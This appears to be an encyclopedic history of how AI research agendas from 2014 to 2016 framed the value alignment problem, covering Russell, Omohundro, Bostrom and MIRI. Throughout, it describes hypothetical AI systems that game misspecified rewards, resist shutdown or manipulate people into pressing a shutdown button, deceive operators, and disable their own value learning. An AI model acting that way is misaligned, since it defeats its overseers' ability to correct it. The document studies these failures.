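# How AI Research Agendas of 2014 to 2016 Framed the Value Alignment Problem

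## What had been said about giving machines the right objective before 2014?

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objective agree with what people value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave it that name in late 2014, and over the next two years a handful of research groups gave it agendas, grants and a formal definition. The worry is that a machine that is very good at pursuing an objective will do harm if its designers chose the objective badly, and that a more capable machine will do more harm. Versions of this worry had been in print since at least 1960, though few AI researchers treated it as a research problem.

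### Agents, rewards and a vacuum cleaner

The later agendas take most of their vocabulary from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, through AI's standard textbook. In its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include even a clock, as a degenerate case with no perceptions, so calling a program an agent does not imply that it has a mind.

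A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a cleaning robot, this would be where it is, which squares are dirty and how full its container is. An action is anything the agent can do in a given state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent uses trial and error to find a policy that makes the sum of those numbers large.

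A Markov decision process puts the pieces together. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the chosen action. "Markov" marks the assumption that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than the present state. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, taking actions a₀, a₁, a₂, its score is

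R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. (For a task of fixed length γ can simply be 1.) Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected score. The calculation takes R as given, and a solution can be perfectly correct for an R that nobody would want.

Economists use the broader notion of a utility function, which Russell and Norvig describe as a map from a state, or a sequence of states, to a real number. Unlike a bare goal such as "reach the destination", a utility function lets an agent settle trade-offs, say between speed and safety, and weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one. For each action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.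 The summed reward of a run is itself a utility function over sequences of states and actions, so "objective" can refer to both.

The textbook also contains an example of an objective going wrong. Russell and Norvig suggest judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in a shift, but warn in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning. In a later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again.

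Suppose the robot scores one point for each unit of dirt it collects, and the floor has ten squares with one unit on each. Collecting a unit takes one step, dumping the whole container back over the ten squares takes another, and the run lasts 100 steps. A robot that cleans the floor and stops scores 10. A robot that keeps dumping the dirt and collecting it again scores 10 points in every cycle of 11 steps. Nine cycles take 99 steps and score 90 points, and the last step adds one more, for a total of 91. No policy can score higher under these rules. The second robot is working correctly, but its objective is misspecified, meaning that maximising it produces results the designers did not want.

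The later edition recommends rewarding the clean floor itself, for example with one point per clean square at every step. That reverses the ranking:

| Behaviour over 100 steps | One point per unit of dirt collected | One point per clean square per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 10 | 955 |
| Clean, dump, clean again | 91 | 496 |

A designer might reward a cleaning robot for the dirt it collects because, according to the 1995 footnote, weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead still doesn't settle how it should work, because a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans hard between long breaks can reach the same average cleanliness. The later edition calls the choice between them a deep philosophical question and leaves it to the reader.

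### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had described the same failure at a larger scale in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His grimmer case was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Its designers could not train it on real wars, so, as with the dirt, they would have to score a substitute, in this case a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

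In a passage that later writers quote, Wiener warned that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, because its action is too fast and irrevocable, they had better make certain beforehand that the purpose they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell's *AI*, an undated set of lecture slides, quotes the passage without the words about speed, but Wiener considered speed half of the problem. Checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and an operator who cannot follow a machine's reasoning in time will not know when to turn it off. A wrong purpose in a slow machine is mostly a nuisance, since somebody notices and fixes it. This suggests two remedies, a better purpose or a better way to interfere, and the agendas of 2014 to 2016 differed in how much they relied on each.

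### Friendly AI and what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, focused on the purpose given to machines far more capable than people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the system has limited intelligence or false beliefs, arguing that it would fail later.

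Yudkowsky also took up a sceptic's example, in which an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers, converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. He replied that the example persuades people only because they, like the sceptic, already know that this behaviour is unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood the human judgement missing from the one-line goal, they might not have to patch loopholes in a short definition. This is a fair answer to the objection that no definition will ever be free of loopholes, but it does not explain how to give a machine that understanding or make the machine act on it.

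Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to set out what such a machine should aim at. The paper begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred wants in a fuller sense, which here is the box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Correcting for missing knowledge is only the first step, because Fred may also want things he wishes he did not want, such as revenge on somebody he hates.

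Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The system would act on these improved wishes where they agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an outcome to require less agreement than bringing one about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the system was to call a programmer or shut itself down, and never guess.

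The proposal contains almost no engineering detail, and Yudkowsky acknowledged this. The paper describes the step that turns facts about Fred's brain into Fred's volition as "something complicated". He also thought the topic was a distraction, because people enjoy arguing about what a friendly machine should do and neglect the harder job of building one that does not wipe them out by default. An AI trained to make humans smile, he wrote, might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The paper did distinguish sharply between a request and the wish behind it. It also raised the question of how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, which does not come up with a vacuum cleaner.

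### Subgoals that serve almost any objective

Steve Omohundro argued that owners could not rely on being able to switch off a capable system with a bad objective. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, describes a robot whose only objective is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so plans that end with somebody turning it off score badly by its utility function. If it can foresee the effects of its actions, it will choose plans that prevent this. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play chess, as they would help with almost any other objective. The robot would also protect its utility function from changes, because a future version with a different one would play less chess. The argument does not assume that the robot feels malice towards people, fear or ambition.

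Chess programs do not resist being switched off, and Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect this of a program that searches only over board positions, which do not include the off switch. His argument assumes a powerful system that models the wider world and itself as part of it. Much of the disagreement was over whether useful AI would have to be like that. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, found the danger plausible in its 2015 review *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, but thought that AI tools that do not work as agents might well come first.

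In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the point more carefully and defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Two such intermediate goals are self-preservation and keeping one's present final goals. Bostrom thought the second was in a sense more fundamental, since software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.

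Together, the theses imply that greater intelligence will not by itself correct a bad objective, and that a harmless-sounding objective does not guarantee harmless behaviour. Some readers concluded more from them than they prove. The first thesis concerns what is possible and does not estimate what engineers are likely to build. The second has exceptions, some of which Bostrom lists himself. For example, an agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible.

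In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used the term "control problem" for the question of how the makers of a machine more intelligent than themselves can control what it does. They can limit what the machine is able to do or shape what it is motivated to do, and Bostrom regarded the limits as a stopgap. Shaping its motives leads to the "value-loading problem", which *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading guide to the book, states as a question: how do you cause an AI to pursue your goals? Bostrom's example is a programmer looking for a utility function that would make an AI promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, so the programmer must define it through other terms until only mathematical operations and memory addresses are left. Philosophers have not managed even the first steps of that definition in ordinary words. One alternative is value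 learning, in which the system learns what to value from evidence. Inferring rewards from human behaviour is a version of this.

### Why the field paid little attention

The best record of what leading AI researchers thought of such ideas comes from a panel on long-term futures convened in 2008 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, all prominent in machine learning. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup proposed outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were.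 The panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Such research could have covered the vacuum cleaner's problem, but the report does not mention it. The report discusses loss of control largely as a worry of futurists, novelists and film-makers.

The warnings met resistance partly because of who was giving them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the safety work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement for overcoming human limits through technology, and that tie probably added to the resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remembered people standing up at his lectures, red in the face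 and screaming. He was a party to the dispute, but his account is consistent with Selman's.

The field's formalism probably mattered more. Russell's slides list AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory as disciplines that all take the utility function as given. A researcher trained that way would blame a bad objective on whoever specified it and not treat it as a research problem. Such mistakes were easy to fix in the systems of the time, since the designer could see the robot dumping dirt and edit the reward. The warnings also gave researchers little to work on, because Yudkowsky had specified no procedure, and Omohundro and Bostrom were reasoning about machines that did not exist.

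Some researchers disagreed with the argument. In his *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed the claim that implementing ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research.

By then, a good fraction of AI researchers were already beginning to take the long-term questions seriously, as progress seemed to be speeding up. Selman thought the main cause of this shift was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Decades of research on planning and reinforcement learning had assumed that somebody would provide the perceptual input, but systems could now see and hear for themselves.

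The organisations that took up these ideas were small or very new. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005. In 2015, GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit started in 2014, published the open letter of January 2015. OpenAI, a research laboratory backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, was founded in 2015, and its researchers co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016.

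## How did the problem come to be called "value alignment" in 2014?

The phrase "value alignment problem" first appeared in print in November 2014, in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short comment Russell wrote for Edge, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's essays. Two researchers had used almost the same words in the title of a 2002 paper, and staff at MIRI remember Russell suggesting "alignment" to them before anyone used it publicly. Dated documents show fairly well when the wording changed, but the only evidence of who thought of it is people's memories, which conflict.

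### The documents

*User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) dealt with a much smaller problem. It began with the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with different values and tries to motivate the agent with suitable incentives. In the paper's version, the principal is a person and the agent is a device that can perceive and do only a limited range of things, so the two also frame the task differently. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that trust between such a pair requires, and proved constructively that these conditions can always be created. AAAI published the paper with those of a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*, where other contributors discussed adaptive cars and safe learning in primates. Few later authors cited it. Russell may have met the phrase there, but no known document shows that he did,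 and "alignment" is an ordinary enough word that he could have chosen it independently.

Russell had been worrying about the consequences of AI for some time without using the term "value alignment". In *The Future of AI*, his slides for a panel at a 2013 conference, he asked what would happen if the field succeeded, and suggested that success might be the last event in human history. He did not mention objectives or values in the slides.

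By February 2014 Russell was describing the problem, though the word "alignment" does not appear in GiveWell's notes of an interview with him, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*. Under the heading "Defining value", he said that nobody knows how to write a utility function without the risk that the machine will make unacceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning does not avoid this, because somebody still has to define when the machine gets its reward. He also thought that research on AI risk was stuck for lack of a technical framework, and that a retreat of a week or two for a dozen researchers might be the best way to start one.

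Drafts of MIRI's first research agenda switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later looked through the drafts and gave these dates in an online discussion, *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*. Phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" had appeared in the drafts earlier.

Russell's comment dates from the same few weeks. He was responding to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which Edge published on 14 November, and his comment went up later that month. On 8 December the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, summarised it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). MIRI may therefore have changed its drafts before the comment was public. If so, the institute must have picked up the word some other way, such as in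 a conversation.

Russell had still not settled on one name when he spoke at a conference in San Juan on 3 January 2015 (the date is from the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). In his slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, two headings read "Value misalignment" and two read "Value alignment", but he called his overall proposal "provably beneficial AI" and elsewhere wrote of "the problem of control".

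### The memories

Bensinger recalled in the same discussion that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014. He wrote that MIRI shortened it to "alignment" so that people would not mistake value learning for the whole problem. Another participant remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the "value alignment problem". *AI alignment*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, also credits Russell with coining that phrase, for what it describes as the main subproblem of aligning an AI's preferences with human ones.

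A third participant in the discussion had asked Russell the question at an event and reported that Russell said he did not coin the name.

In a longer account, written after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, Bensinger said that Russell and MIRI both wanted a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" and disliked Bostrom's "control problem". By his account, Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both sides began to use it in public. Bensinger advised readers to take this history with a grain of salt. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director from 2015, had skimmed it and said that it did not quite match his recollections, but was perhaps better than nothing. Soares was commenting on the whole account, which is mostly about what MIRI meant by "alignment", and not specifically on the story of the conversation.

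The reports can be reconciled if Russell recommended a word to MIRI that he hadn't invented, and denied coining the name for that reason. But his denial is second-hand, as is much of the evidence for crediting him, and several people who credited him belonged to one small circle and may have been repeating one another. The documents support the narrower claim that Russell was the first to publish the phrase "value alignment problem" in its current sense.

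### Russell's case for changing the field

Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had argued that talk of superintelligent machines was a kind of religion that had attached itself to a useful branch of engineering. He asked readers to imagine cheap, printable drones that kill people. He thought it would make little difference whether teenagers or an AI program sent them out, because the danger lies in the device that acts on the physical world. Worrying about the program, he argued, distracts people from the political problem of controlling the device.

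Russell agreed that many warnings about AI were unconvincing, especially those that extrapolated from the growth of computing power or expected machines to become conscious and evil. He thought that Lanier's other commentators were answering those warnings and ignoring the better arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. His own argument depends only on a machine being very good at making decisions. His slides also contain an answer to the point about drones, although he did not address it to Lanier. He argued there that an internet connection is more than enough for a machine to affect humanity, since people do so with words. If that is right, controlling dangerous devices will not be enough, because a capable system could get people to act for it.

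In his 2015 essay for Edge, Russell wrote that AI researchers' main goal has nearly always been to build machines that are better at making decisions. In practice, they take a utility function as given and look for ways to maximise its expected value. Work on search and learning improves the maximising, and work on perception improves the information that goes into it, but neither improves the utility function itself.

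Russell concluded that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". His example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. It might invent astonishing technologies while converting all the matter it can reach into paper clips, but any ordinary person would think its decisions stupid.

Researchers usually argued that an AI system is not to blame if its decisions are excellent and only its utility function is wrong. Russell questioned this, writing that people would say it was his fault if he behaved that way. We expect a competent person to learn both how the world works and what is desirable, and he wanted to hold machines to the same standard. On this view, finding out what people value, previously a job for whoever supplied the specification, becomes part of the work of AI.

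The comparison with people does not show that learning is the best remedy, though it is persuasive about what to call intelligent. A designer might instead write a better objective, or build a system too limited to do much damage with a bad one. Russell considered several alternatives in the slides. A system sealed off from the world is safe only if nobody uses its output, so the seal can never be complete. A machine that only answers questions might still need an agent inside it to direct its own computations. Another proposal was to have one very capable machine check the design of the next, which helps only if checking an agent is easier than making decisions as good as that agent's. He left the last two as open questions. His case for learning values therefore rested partly on the gaps in the other options.

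In "Of Myths and Moonshine", Stuart Russell added Omohundro's point about subgoals, which implies that a mistake in a capable system's objective may be hard to correct later. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and to treat alignment as an intrinsic part of its work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He did not ask for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible and misdirected.

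Russell thought it was enough to argue convincingly that AI had a more than infinitesimal chance of being disastrous, and he did not claim to have proved that it would be. When people said the technology was centuries away, he pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day. The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it doesn't show how likely this danger is, since many confident denials have turned out to be correct.

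### The variable left out

Russell argued that an objective can produce a terrible result merely by being incomplete. If the state of the world depends on n variables and the machine's objective includes only k of them, he wrote, a machine that maximises the objective will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. People who care about one of those variables may hate the solution. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which you get what you ask for and not what you want.

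Take ten units of a resource, say land, to be split between crops and housing. Let x be the units used for crops and y the units used for housing, so that x + y = 10. People need some of both, and the value they get from a split is x times y. Since y = 10 − x, this value is

x(10 − x)

which is greatest at x = 5, where it equals 25. Now tell a machine to maximise x alone. It puts all ten units into crops, leaves none for housing, and people get 10 × 0 = 0.

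| Crops (x) | Housing (y) | Machine's score (x) | Value to people (xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Housing takes up land that could have grown crops, and the machine's objective gives no value to keeping the housing.

The rows in between suggest why the flaw might go unnoticed. Suppose the land starts with two units of crops and eight of housing, and the machine is too weak to convert more than three units. It raises its own score from 2 to 5, and people's value rises from 16 to 25. Anyone testing it would conclude that the objective was good. A stronger machine with the same objective keeps converting land past the best point and destroys everything the weaker one gained.

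Russell's qualifier "often" matters because the harm requires two conditions. The missing variable must compete with the ones in the objective, and people must be unable to make up for losing it with more of something else. If crops and housing did not compete for land, a machine maximising crops would have no reason to touch the housing. If people valued the two at x + y, every split would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm. Omohundro's point about resources makes the first condition more likely for capable machines, because a system that can use almost any energy or matter for its task brings almost everything else into competition with that task.

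Omitting a value can also do much more damage than slightly misjudging its weight. Suppose a machine knows that people want both crops and housing but gives crops a little too much weight, so that it maximises x to the power 0.6 times y to the power 0.4. It chooses six units of crops and four of housing, which people value at 24, one point below the best. With 100 units of land, the best split is worth 2,500, the slightly wrong machine achieves 2,400, and the machine that ignores housing still achieves nothing. The small error always loses 4% of the possible value in this example, but small errors about real human values may do more damage. Russell's 2015 essay included this among the difficulties, saying that researchers did not yet understand how much the damage from small errors in alignment grows as decision-making improves.

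### Why he was optimistic

Russell suggested that a machine could learn what people value by watching them, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about when the owner wants coffee. The robot learns to take the owner's wishes into account, not to want coffee itself.

He admitted that this would be hard in practice, since people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values vary from place to place. But there is an enormous amount of evidence about how people act and, more usefully, about how they judge each other's actions. He compared this to customary international law, which rests only on what states do out of a sense of obligation. Machines could also share what they learn, to the extent that people share values. He saw no reason why learning values should be intrinsically harder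 than learning how the rest of the world works. That last claim is the most doubtful, because a machine can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather but never observes a person's values directly.

Russell also expected commercial pressure to help, because household robots and self-driving cars have to work among people, and their makers need to solve some version of the problem long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. This is a sound reason to expect progress on what paying customers want, but a weaker reason to expect machines to respect people who are not customers.

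His last and most original reason was that a designer could make the machine averse to risk and give it a very broad prior, meaning that it starts by treating many different accounts of human values as possible. Before doing anything serious, such a machine ought to talk to people at length and study their history and literature to find out what they want.

The land example shows why a machine might do this without anyone telling it to ask. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that people value x times y and an even chance that they value only crops, at 2.5 points a unit. The best possible result is then 25 in either case. If it has to act at once, its expected score is

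½ · x(10 − x) + ½ · 2.5x

which is greatest at x = 6.25, where it comes to about 19.5. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it can score 25 whichever account is true. The question is therefore worth about 5.5 points to it, and it will ask as long as asking costs less than that. A very cautious machine that looked only at the worst case would choose 7.5 units of crops if it could not ask, which guarantees 18.75 either way. By contrast, a machine that is certain people care only about crops expects to gain nothing from a conversation, and takes all the land.

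The approach depends on the machine being uncertain about the right things. If its prior gives no probability to housing mattering, no amount of conversation will convince it otherwise. A broad prior makes such a gap less likely, but someone still has to choose the prior.

### Replies

Readers of "Of Myths and Moonshine" soon objected to the phrase "provably aligned". One argued online that people's values are not provably aligned with one another, so no machine could be aligned with everyone's. He also thought that no such proof was possible, because "human being" has no mathematical definition, just as "bald" has no definition that settles every borderline case. Another replied that an AI could still serve some combination of everyone's values reasonably well, unless those values conflict dramatically. This answers the claim that alignment with many people is impossible, but leaves open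 how to choose the combination and who chooses it.

Others doubted that people have utility functions at all. One asked for the utility function of an addict who phones his dealer knowing he will feel worse tomorrow. A function that describes what the addict does will not describe what makes him happy, so a machine that learned only from his behaviour would help him buy the drug. Russell had conceded that people are weak-willed, and he wanted machines to study people's attitudes, including their regrets. That might help here, but he had not explained how a machine should weigh those attitudes against behaviour.

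Another proposal was to drop the search for values and give the machine a simple rule to do nothing to people or their property without permission. But every action affects somebody, and even a machine that only thinks draws electricity from the grid. To follow the rule, the machine needs to know which effects matter to people, which is close to what Russell wanted it to learn.

The question of whose values was still open two years later. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on an international politics blog by someone just back from a conference on beneficial AI, reported that AI researchers, when pressed, usually said they meant the user's values, whereas Russell had written of the values of the human race. The post called the narrower version a matter of preferences and gave the example of an app designed to be its user's best friend. The app might irritate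 a stressed user by clearing his diary of meetings he needs to attend, but an app that learned to serve a user who hates people would be far worse, so a good assistant would have to know when to refuse.

A reader replied under the post that most people care about others, so a machine that properly modelled one person's preferences would already take the community into account. The reader also questioned whether the machine needed to maximise anything, since it could instead compare a proposed action with many past cases that people had judged acceptable or unacceptable. The first point addresses the selfish assistant, but not the user who wishes others harm. The dispute has continued. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) returns to the principal-agent framework that Shapiro and Shachter used, and argues that one should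 ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

The name spread anyway. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $342,727 from the Future of Life Institute for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", which aimed to have AI systems learn from observation what people want. MIRI's second research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) cites Russell's 2014 comment for two obstacles to building safe systems: objectives that do not match human values, and the subgoals that capable systems adopt in pursuing their objectives.

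## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mean by an aligned system?

MIRI's December 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, defined an aligned smarter-than-human system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals" (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Russell's phrase was about the goals, but Soares and Fallenstein cared just as much about reliability and gave it more pages than anything else.

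The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) saw three challenges. Designers must build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it, specify beneficial goals, and make sure the agent cooperates while they correct their inevitable mistakes. The matching parts of the agenda are "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", "The Value Learning Problem" and "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six supporting papers, four on reliability, one on correction and one on values.

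### Reliability

Soares and Fallenstein distrusted testing. They described an evolutionary search program that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features people thought relevant.

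MIRI's researchers wanted a formal account of the problem that an intelligent system is supposed to solve, and took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching the tree of possible moves. Real chess programs don't search the whole tree, but their designers know that the shortcuts are meant to approximate a full search.

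The missing theory of general intelligence had four parts: how an agent should model a world that includes the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about logical facts it doesn't have time to work out, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself.

The problem of how a system should make choices illustrates what the institute meant. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects, against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Under standard causal reasoning, the program treats the copy's move as fixed because it can't physically affect it. Defecting then gains a point whatever the copy does, so both programs defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs must make the same move, so if the program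 had cooperated, both would have got 2.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that also covers less certain cases, such as an opponent that makes the same move as the agent only 98% of the time. If the agent treats that 98% as a simple probability, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. Nobody had satisfactorily explained when that calculation is legitimate.

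The points could stand for anything, so even a machine with excellent goals could throw away value this way. Soares and Fallenstein feared that causal reasoning was good enough to build a superintelligent system, even though its flaws would lead that system systematically astray.

### A button the machine does not mind

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted agents that reason as if they might be incomplete and dangerously flawed, and so accept correction. They called such reasoning corrigible. They argued that penalising deception would not produce this reasoning, because a clever machine would look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception did not cover.

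Soares and Fallenstein's test case was the shutdown problem. If a machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off, it will try to stop people pressing the off button. If its designers award it 12 points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening people. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. This is roughly the idea behind Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" technique, which Soares and Fallenstein considered a partial solution.

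One gap is that a machine indifferent to whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep it working. If maintaining the wiring lowers its score by even a hundredth of a point, it will let the wiring decay. MIRI's paper "Corrigibility" addressed such problems but did not solve them. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the institute's agenda of July 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew of a design that leaves a machine indifferent to the button, gives it a reason to preserve the button and lets it hold reasonable beliefs about how the button works.

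### Learning what to value

Soares and Fallenstein later revised the 2014 agenda as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and renamed its section on values "Value Specification". The new name is broader, since learning is only one way to specify a goal, but the section's text barely changed and still says that an agent must learn its operators' preferences.

A footnote added in revision suggests that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, because the authors would not want to benefit people at the expense of sentient animals or machines. They also changed their claim that their theory would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design, replacing the word with "markedly", and conceded that it was less clear whether the problems could be fully solved.

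*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses this part at length, starting with why hand-written objectives fail. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building a machine to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The machine could do this most efficiently by making small animatronic dolls. With 1,000 kilograms of material it can build 20 smiling figures of 50 kilograms or 20,000 of 50 grams, and only the number of figures affects its score. The objective leaves out the variables of size and moral worth, like the housing in Russell's argument. Hibbard later accepted the criticism.

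Patching the objective does not help much. If the designers forbid dolls, the machine may drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each patch blocks one way of reaching the same high count. Soares thought it unwise to build a machine that searches for such ways, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

A machine that can work out what its designers meant would not necessarily do it. Soares pointed out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives anyway. One critic replied online that a machine able to deceive its operators must already be able to predict what they would object to, so designers could use that prediction as its goal. Another reader answered that predicting that somebody will hate a plan is easier than finding the plan that best fulfils their values. The critic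 still has a point, because avoiding every plan people would hate would be a real gain. But somebody has to build the machine to act on its predictions, because, as Soares argued, it would not do so by itself.

Soares proposed instead that a system learn values from labelled examples. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in pictures, yet programs learn to do it from pictures that people have labelled. A value learner would do the same with outcomes, but it could also learn the wrong feature, one that merely coincides with the labels in its examples. Soares retold a story about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness. In the 2016 agenda's version, the program was meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, so it is safest to treat the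 story as a parable. Taylor and colleagues add a better-attested case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a program to classify insects on microscope slides. The program relied on the size of the air bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

A machine trained on examples of happy people labelled good and suffering people labelled bad could not tell from those examples whether smiling dolls are good. Soares wanted the machine to notice this ambiguity and ask the programmers about it. It would also have to identify which ambiguities matter. Otherwise, it might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest.

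Labels can also lose their meaning when the machine's model of the world improves. This can happen even in an easy case such as diamond, which has an exact definition. Suppose programmers want diamond and score each outcome by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine adopts a better physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Since the new model may contain nothing labeled as an atom, every outcome may get the same score, and the machine would then act on the tiny remaining chance that the old physics was right. A chemist would recognize a nucleus with six protons as carbon, but Soares had no general method for making a machine do so.

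A value learner might stop itself from learning. Suppose it rates a world full of smiling dolls at 100 and foresees that more training will make it build fewer of them, a result it currently rates at 5. If it can delete the part of itself that learns, it will. Russell's uncertain machine has less reason to do this, because training gives it evidence about a goal it already has, whereas training replaces the ratings of Soares's learner. Taylor and colleagues agreed that uncertainty could make a machine careful with its operators, but warned that the old incentives would return as soon as it became confident but wrong about what people value. A machine that was sure people value only the sensation of pleasure might gather resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

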